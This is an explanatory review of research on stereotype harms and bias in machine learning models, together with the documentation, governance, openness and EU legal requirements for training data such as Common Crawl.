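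In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) measured people's reactions to photo-search software that sometimes detects objects that aren't there. They distinguished "pragmatic" harm, a change in someone's beliefs, attitudes or behavior toward a group, from "experiential" harm, the bad feelings people report.

They began by asking 80 Americans which of 80 everyday objects are stereotypically linked with men or women. More than half saw such a link for only 13 objects, including handbags and trucks. Nobody saw one for 18 others, including keyboards, although earlier researchers had treated a link between keyboards and men as a stereotype.

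The team then showed 600 people a page of search results containing errors. One group saw women wrongly labeled as pictured with ovens, another saw men with the same error, and a third saw women wrongly labeled as pictured with bowls. Afterwards the three groups did not differ significantly in their beliefs or attitudes, or in how they tagged and captioned other photographs. Another 100 people rated how harmful they personally found such errors on a scale from 0 to 9. Women rated errors that reinforced a stereotype 1.06 points higher than neutral ones. Among men the difference was 0.18 points, which was not statistically significant.

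A larger experiment with 300 people and 60 objects found that women were more upset by errors that reinforced stereotypes, such as a skirt on a woman, and men by errors that violated them, such as a skirt on a man. The effect was strongest for things people wear. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the men felt their masculinity was threatened or disliked people who cross gender lines. They argue that designers should give complaints with these motives less weight, and so should not rely only on reports of harm to decide which errors to fix.

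Wang and colleagues agree with Chien and Danks that a stereotyped output can cause harm but is not itself a harm, and that hurt feelings matter even if nobody's behavior changes. Both accounts need a moral standard from outside psychology, because each includes a case in which a change that may be right leaves men worse off. However, Wang and colleagues count treating a group worse as one of the harms to measure, while Chien and Danks consider it a symptom of a harm in somebody's mind.

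The experiment with 600 people counts against the assumption that stereotyped output quickly changes people's minds. Chien and Danks had already warned against this assumption, because people reason about what they see. Wang and colleagues think the effects are probably too slow and diffuse for a survey to detect. This is plausible, since one page of search results adds little to a lifetime of stereotypes. The best evidence so far of harm to individuals therefore concerns their feelings, and it comes from American participants and covers only gender.

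### Groups portrayed as all alike

Psychologists have found that people tend to see members of less powerful groups as more alike, a form of stereotyping that need not involve any particular trait. In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) tested whether ChatGPT does something similar. They asked gpt-3.5-turbo for 30-word texts in 13 formats, such as a biography or a funny story, about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. They collected 500 responses to each prompt, for a total of 52,000 texts.

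They then used BERT to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, and calculated how similar these lists were for every pair of answers to the same prompt. In the most similar pair of stories about African American men, both heroes overcame stereotypes in "a world divided by prejudice". Texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more alike than texts about White Americans, compared with 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. The gap between women and men was only 0.037. Texts about minorities dealt with hardship more often, but this explained only part of the difference.

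The racial gaps appeared with all six alternative measures of similarity that the team tried. This agreement is limited evidence because all six relied on models from the same family as BERT, which may have biases of their own. Lee later tested GPT-4 without any such model, by measuring how varied its one-word or one-phrase completions were. *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the bias changed greatly with the situation and the wording of the prompt, and that the earlier result may have come partly from the measuring tool. The original prompts also named each group outright. Writers seldom specify that a man is a White American, so that prompt is more unusual than those naming other groups.

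*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) found that models answering questions as members of a demographic group gave less varied answers than actual members did, in every group tested. A researcher who replaced survey participants with a model would therefore miss some of the disagreement within a group, whether or not the model treats minorities worse than majorities.

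### Whether alignment training removes the bias

Developers train models to be helpful and harmless partly to prevent output of this kind. In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training helps transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people. They compared 16 versions of Llama and Pythia models. Some had only been trained to predict text. Others had also been fine-tuned on examples of good answers, trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), or both. DPO uses pairs of answers to train a model to favor the one that people preferred.

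The researchers gave the models 90,000 openings such as "Alex is genderfluid and", using 100 names, 50 gender identities and 18 ways of stating them. A classifier labelled each continuation by whether it portrayed the person negatively. The table shows the share of texts about gender-diverse people that were labelled negative minus the same share for people with a binary gender, in percentage points.

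| Model | No further training | Fine-tuning | DPO | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

DPO alone narrowed the gap in three of the four models, though only barely in Llama 7B, and no version closed it. Fine-tuning followed by DPO widened the gap in three models and left it unchanged in the fourth. After DPO, Llama 13B continued a sentence about an "out and proud bigender person" with text in which the person was living a lie and feared being fired. The untrained version had generated text about a slow but important transition.

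The classifier is a crude measure for such texts. Gender-diverse people do lose jobs because of prejudice, and a sympathetic story about that may be classified as negative even though it demeans no one. The comparison between versions of a model is more informative because the same classifier scored them all. Ovalle and colleagues also found that developers were unlikely to notice the problem, since the published bias tests for 15 leading models covered men and women thoroughly but barely covered other genders.

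Other evidence is more favorable to later training. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, tested 56 models for a tendency to praise "us" and disparage "them", and concluded that curating data and fine-tuning on instructions can reduce it. Alignment training evidently reduces the biases that its data addresses. The models in Ovalle's study are small and several years old, so the table doesn't show how large the gap is in current products.

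### Bias in agents' decisions

Models may also avoid expressing prejudice when asked about it but still make biased decisions. Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, had six models invent characters with a given gender, race or political leaning and then make a decision as each character. The four decisions were whether to flee a possible flood, whether to join a protest against official advice, whether to share a negative article about a rival candidate, and whether to train as an astronaut or a plumber. The study used 100 characters for each identity in each scenario. The researchers measured bias as the difference between the highest and lowest rates of a decision among the identities.

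With GPT-4o, only one of 100 Asian characters joined the protest, while every Black and Native American character did, a gap of 0.99 in participation rates. Across the 12 combinations of identity and scenario, GPT-4o's average gap was 0.549, and 11 of the gaps were statistically significant. To test the model's stated views, the team told it that someone had made a certain decision and asked for the person's most likely gender, race or politics. It showed bias in only one case, answering "liberal" every time for the protester.

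The older GPT-3 showed the reverse pattern, with significant bias in all 12 direct tests but only two of the simulations. Li and colleagues conclude that newer models are less biased in what they say but more biased in what their characters do. However, GPT-3's characters mostly made the same choice whoever they were, so its low bias in the simulations may reflect poor role-playing. The instructions also encouraged GPT-4o to connect identity with behavior. In the flood scenario, the researchers asked it to describe how likely the person would be to evacuate, and without that request it showed no bias by gender or race.

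Some of these differences exist among real people. The researchers found six that several studies supported, such as women evacuating more often than men, and GPT-4o's characters differed in the same direction on all six. But GPT-4o exaggerated the differences, as the image generator did. The characters also behaved as if a single label determined their behavior. Those with a stated political leaning fled the flood 39 percent of the time on average, and those with a stated gender fled 73 percent of the time, although real people have both. A government that tested an evacuation plan on such characters could misjudge who needs help.

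Stereotypes of this kind still appear in newer models. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Straattaal, a way of speaking Dutch that developed among young people of many ethnic backgrounds. Nearly all the models associated it with stereotypes, most strongly about social class. The method differs from Li's, so the result supports the general finding but doesn't replicate the experiment.

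### How far the tests can be trusted

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, object to the common practice of inferring models' cultural values from their answers to surveys designed for people. They put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often changed the results by more than the typical difference between countries. Even when they prompted the models to answer as people from a given country would, the models' answers differed from human answers by more than human answers differ between countries.

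Khan and colleagues tested a claim by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale, which forced it to prefer one side, and it ranked some countries above others. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. The ranking therefore depends on the format, but this does not prove the model impartial, since developers may have trained it to give the neutral answer to such questions.

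The objection applies most directly to Li and colleagues, who gave the characters two choices but offered "unknown" as an answer to the direct questions. That difference may explain part of the contrast between words and actions. It can't explain the whole result, because the Asian and Black characters faced the same two choices and still decided differently.

Lee's finding can also change with the wording, as the follow-up on GPT-4 showed. This is less of a concern for Ovalle and colleagues, who varied the names and phrasing and let the models write freely. It is barely a concern for Bianchi and colleagues, who used no survey and got similar images from other prompts, and it does not apply to Wang and colleagues, who tested people. Khan and colleagues do not claim that testing a model's values is hopeless, and they recommend that researchers register their plans in advance, as Lee's and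 Wang's teams did, and try to disprove their own results.

*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tested whether models show the same biases in different settings. It asked models thousands of opinion questions directly, then asked each question in 30 scenarios. Only about a quarter of the biases found under direct questioning persisted across the scenarios. In the one model whose training the researchers could follow from start to finish, most of these persistent biases were present before any fine-tuning.

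People who test products for a living have more basic complaints. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 of them in summer 2024, half from large technology companies. At most two of the 12 used any given published test or dataset, and all of them had rejected some because they measured the wrong thing or did not suit the product. One found that many samples in a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate-speech detectors merely contained words about gender. Another needed tests for the workplace, where people write differently than in casual chat.

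Half of the interviewees distrusted public benchmarks altogether, because the questions may have been in a model's training data. Some didn't know what score should worry them, and some put off measuring harms they couldn't fix. The sample was small and few invitees took part, so the interviews can show what problems exist but not how common they are. None of the 12 had rejected a test for giving unstable results, which is Khan's main objection. Harvey and colleagues suspect that the tests had usually been rejected for other reasons before anyone checked for instability.

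## Documentation and governance of training data

Tests of a finished model can reveal a bias, but they seldom show which texts or images the model learned it from. Tracing the source requires documentation that describes where a dataset came from, what it contains and what it is fit for. Changing the data requires governance, meaning the rules and institutions that decide who may collect, hold, use and withdraw it. A dataset can have either one without the other. For example, a company can accurately describe a million forum posts without giving the people who wrote them any say in how it uses the posts, and an archive can strictly control papers that nobody has cataloged.

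Writing a dataset's description while building it is one way to avoid what Bender and colleagues called documentation debt. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) proposed a format for this, a structured summary for people deciding whether to use a dataset. Much of a data card is information that readers could not work out from the data alone, such as why its makers collected it. Data cards supplement two earlier formats: the datasheet, a longer document about a dataset, and the model card, which describes a trained model.

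Over two years at Google, Pushkarna and colleagues wrote 22 data cards with 12 teams and combined the recurring questions into a template covering 31 aspects of a dataset. When they asked 30 colleagues for examples of good documentation, nobody could name one, though they quickly gave examples of bad documentation. The colleagues also said that "known unknowns" mattered as much as known facts. In a good card, the makers therefore list what is missing and state whether they are keeping it secret or don't know it.

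### A data card for a web crawl

Common Crawl, the largest free collection of web pages, shows how far a card can go. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, interviewed its director and its main engineer in mid-2023 and read years of its public discussions. A shortened card based on those findings looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
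| Publisher | A small California nonprofit, founded in 2007 by Gil Elbaz, who had just left Google |
| Purpose | To give researchers and small companies the kind of data that only large search engines had |
| Contents | More than 9.5 petabytes, almost all of it text |
| Collection | About three billion pages a month, around half of them from addresses crawled before |
| Languages | Mostly English, partly because sites in several languages show the American crawler their English version |
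| Known gaps | Sites that block the crawler, including Facebook and most of the *New York Times* |
| Suitable uses | Left to each user to decide |
| Share of the web covered | Cannot be completed |
| Amount of hateful or explicit material | Cannot be completed |
| Consent of the people who wrote the pages or appear in them | Cannot be completed |

Nobody knows what share of the web Common Crawl covers, because nobody knows how big the web is. The director called the web "practically infinite", and the engineer said it was "absolutely not true" that Common Crawl contains all of it. Without knowing the web's size, the staff also cannot say how representative their sample is.

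The amount of hateful material is easier to estimate, and outside researchers have found a good deal of it. Common Crawl leaves such pages in and does not label them. Its director explains that someone studying how common hate speech is in a particular country needs to find it in the data. Any estimate would also depend on how hateful material is defined, and what counts as offensive varies by place and period.

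Nobody asked for consent from the people who wrote the text or are mentioned in it. A site's owner can block the crawler, but these people usually don't own the site. Better documentation could include an estimate of the hate speech in the data, but it could not supply consent, which somebody has to obtain when collecting the data.

### Who controls the data

In *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022) designed institutions to govern training data. They belonged to BigScience, a year-long research workshop with more than 1,000 participants from 60 countries that aimed to train a multilingual language model in the open.

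The data governance scheme has six roles, and one organization can fill several. Rights-holders have a legal claim to the data because they made it, own it or appear in it. Providers bring data into the scheme, hosts store it and control access, and modelers train models on it. A data stewardship organization is the forum where all of them agree on rules. Lawyers and advocacy groups fill the sixth role by helping them do this.

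Take a radio station that wants to share transcripts of its phone-in shows for research but not for commercial use.

1. The station, which is both rights-holder and provider, signs a license with a host. The license limits use to research, and the station can ask for something in return, such as a cleaned-up copy of the transcripts.
2. The host decides whether to accept the transcripts, stores them and may remove personal details.
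3. A university that wants to train a model signs a second agreement, this time with the host. It repeats the station's conditions, adds any of the host's own and forbids the university to pass copies on.
4. A caller finds their phone number in the transcripts and asks the host to delete it. If the request is legitimate under the local rules, the host must do so.
5. After a fixed period, the university has to replace its copy with the host's current version, and the phone number disappears there too.

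The scheme depends on the ban on sharing copies, because deletion by the host achieves little if other copies are in circulation. The ban also conflicts with scientific replication, because researchers who want to repeat an experiment need the exact original dataset, including anything people have since asked to withdraw. Deleting a text also does not remove it from a model already trained on it.

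Jernite and colleagues want hosts in many countries, so that people who complain to a host share its law and its idea of what is private. Providers can write their own licenses, as Māori groups in New Zealand have done, and the stewardship organization offers a standard license to those who cannot afford a lawyer. Drafting agreements that are valid in every region was one of the hardest parts of the work.

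The paper describes a proposal and includes a draft license. BigScience did train its model, Bloom, and documented the training data in detail. But according to Baack, that data included a filtered version of Common Crawl, because the researchers feared that leaving it out would make Bloom hard to compare with earlier models. Although BigScience had its own governance group, it therefore trained Bloom partly on text whose authors had not agreed to this use.

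### From the crawl to the training data

Bloom, like most large language models, was trained partly on text from Common Crawl. More than 80 percent of GPT-3's training text came from the same source. In a submission to a British government consultation on copyright, Common Crawl estimated that it supplies 70 to 90 percent of the training text for nearly all the world's large language models. Its choice of pages therefore affects almost everyone who builds these models.

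Since 2017 Common Crawl has ranked sites mainly by "harmonic centrality", a measure of how easily a site can be reached by following links from other sites. In the usual formula, a site that links directly to the one being scored adds 1 to its score, a site two links away adds 1/2, a site three links away adds 1/3, and so on. The crawler visits high-scoring sites more often and takes more pages from them. This method keeps out spam, but it also passes over communities that few others link to, as Bender and colleagues had feared.

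Model builders then filter the crawl with word lists and classifiers, as the makers of the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus and GPT-3 did. They also usually keep only one language, most often English, and remove duplicates. For a popular version called Pile-CC, the research group EleutherAI trained its classifier on pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times. Such a classifier can let through poor writing that resembles good writing. EleutherAI then adjusted how closely other pages had to resemble the Reddit-shared ones until the dataset was the size it wanted.

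Baack credits Common Crawl with letting small teams build models and outsiders inspect the data, and holds both Common Crawl and the model builders responsible for the faults. Baack recommends setting up independent organizations solely to filter the crawl and keep revising their filters in response to criticism. Baack also recommends that Common Crawl change its terms of use to require model builders to disclose how they filtered its data.

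### Racial classification as datasets grow

A larger crawl might dilute any stereotypes that filters leave in, or it might add more. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 14 versions of CLIP, a model that links images to text. Some were trained on 400 million captioned images and others on 2 billion, all of which the nonprofit LAION had extracted from Common Crawl.

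The researchers used portraits of 597 paid participants in identical gray T-shirts, who had stated their race and gender. For each portrait, a model scored eight captions of the form "A photo of a ...", ending in "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person". OpenAI had used all of these except "human being" in its own test of CLIP. The animal captions hardly ever scored highest, but "criminal" often did. The table gives the percentage of men's portraits for which "criminal" scored highest, first for the smaller dataset and then for the larger.

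| Model | Parameters | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 151 million | 99 → 80 | 98 → 51 | 89 → 33 | 89 → 10 |
| ViT-B-16 | 150 million | 89 → 49 | 84 → 38 | 63 → 27 | 42 → 10 |
| ViT-L-14 | 428 million | 12 → 77 | 2 → 71 | 8 → 61 | 0 → 29 |

All three models labeled Black men as criminals more often than other men, whichever dataset they were trained on. In the largest model, the additional data raised the rate for Black men by 65 percentage points and for Latino men by 69. In the two smaller models, it lowered the rate for every group of men.

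Birhane and colleagues conclude that larger datasets make racist stereotypes worse, but their results do not support so broad a claim. Only three of the designs they tested were available with both datasets, and the increase occurred in one of them. LAION had also relaxed its rule for how well a caption must match its image, so the datasets differed in more than size. The model had to choose from a fixed list, a weakness that Khan and colleagues also found in opinion surveys, and seven of the eight options were insulting. Birhane and colleagues say that rewording the captions could reverse the results. The study does show that using five times as much data does not reliably fix the problem.

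### Synthetic data

Developers can also generate data instead of collecting it. Whitney and Norman became concerned about this while using computer-generated faces to evaluate a facial recognition system, and they describe two risks in *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024).

They call the first "diversity-washing". A developer whose photographs show too few people of some group can generate more until the numbers balance. This seems to answer the criticism, but much of the variety in real faces comes from culture, which a developer cannot add by adjusting a number. A generator might produce the right range of skin tones and still miss how people in a community wear their hair or cover their heads. The system would then pass its test but still misidentify the same people.

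The second risk is that synthetic data can make consent violations harder to police. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models trained on improperly collected data, and its cases have depended on showing that people had not consented. IBM faced a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law over a collection of photographs called "Diversity in Faces". Synthetic faces usually come from a generator trained on photographs of real people, but none of those people can identify a synthetic picture as their own, so a regulator may never hear of the case because there is no one to complain.

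Whitney and Norman base their argument on one evaluation and the record of enforcement, and they don't measure how often either problem occurs. They don't object to synthetic data made from pictures of people who consented to that use. A data card would help here too, if it named the generator and described its training data.

### Openness

One proposed remedy is for developers to publish what they used, and many say they do. In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) checked 40 text generators and six image generators that their makers describe as open. They rated each model on 14 criteria, such as whether the maker had released the training data, the code, a datasheet and the weights (the model's parameters). Each criterion was scored 1 for open, 0.5 for partly open and 0 for closed.

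Liesenfeld and Dingemanse ranked text generators by openness, and BloomZ, the chat version of Bloom, came near the top. Meta also advertised Llama 2 as open source, but described its training data only as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" and did not release more than a million human judgments used in later training. Roughly the bottom third of the text generators offered the weights and little else. Models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral all ranked low. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse use the term "open-washing" for advertising models as open source while releasing so little, and they suspect that companies are vague about data mainly to avoid lawsuits.

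A total score gives a software package the same weight as the training data, so a company can improve its rating by meeting the easier criteria. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that users weight the criteria to suit their purpose. Almost half of the text generators would count as open if releasing the model weights were enough, but only a handful would if the data for later training had to be public. The scheme has since grown into the European Open Source AI Index. In December 2025, the index's website described Mistral 3, a newer family of models, as "lightweight on openness".

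Open datasets can also harm the people whose data they contain. Auditors could find misogynistic and pornographic material in LAION's datasets because anyone could inspect them, but copies of an open dataset can circulate long after its publisher removes material from the original. Some BigScience participants, especially those with ties to Africa and South-East Asia, warned that completely open data invites exploitation, since outsiders can profit from a community's language and give nothing back.

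### Participation

The other remedy is to give the people affected a say. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) reviews developers' attempts to do this and grades them on a scale from consulting people to letting them own the project. Paying workers to choose the better of two answers is only consultation, because the developer has already decided what the choices are for. Anthropic went a step further when it had about 1,000 American adults vote on principles for a model to follow. But the participants had no control over how their votes would change the model, and no say in what data it learned from or whether to build it.

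Suresh and colleagues believe that such efforts are limited. A team building software to match food donations with charities knows whom to invite, but a foundation model has no fixed use, so nobody can list the people it will affect or foresee their objections. The researchers propose a "subfloor" layer between the general model and the finished product, where people in one field agree on shared tools and rules. In reproductive health, for example, patients and clinicians could set standards once for every fertility chatbot to build on.

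This makes participation manageable, but it comes late. The developer has already trained the general model by the time the patients meet, and whatever they build on it inherits its faults. Under the BigScience scheme, a radio station can negotiate before training begins, because a dataset's sources can be identified even when the model's uses cannot. But the people who appear in the data may be quite different from those the model later affects, such as fertility patients, who gain little from the station's license.

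### What European law requires

Researchers have mostly had to rely on persuasion. In the European Union, the AI Act now obliges companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must fill in. It asks for

- the types of data, the languages and the approximate size, where one of the three options for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words);
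- the names of large public datasets;
- the names of the company's crawlers, when they ran, and the top 10 percent of the sites they took material from, measured by volume;
- whether the company used licensed data, its own users' data or the output of other models;
- what the company did to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content.

The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and companies have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. Under the notice, the EU's AI Office could enforce the duty from August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse had worried that companies would call their models open source to escape the Act's stricter documentation rules, but the open-source exemption does not cover the summary.

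The summary is clearly better documentation than Llama 2's single vague phrase, but it falls well short of a data card. Companies need not disclose the proportions of their sources or explain why they chose them. The list of sites covers only what a company's own crawlers collected. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a company that relies on it can give its name, a link and a general account of how it selected pages. Readers can look up what Common Crawl holds, but not which pages the company kept after filtering, which is what Baack wanted to know. The law also allows for documentation debt by letting companies leave gaps for older models if they can no longer find the information.

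The summary is much less useful for governance. The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that companies tell rights-holders on request whether they trained on material from a particular site. The AI Office will not check whether a company used a given work. An author who finds their website on the list must still turn to copyright or data protection law to have the text removed.
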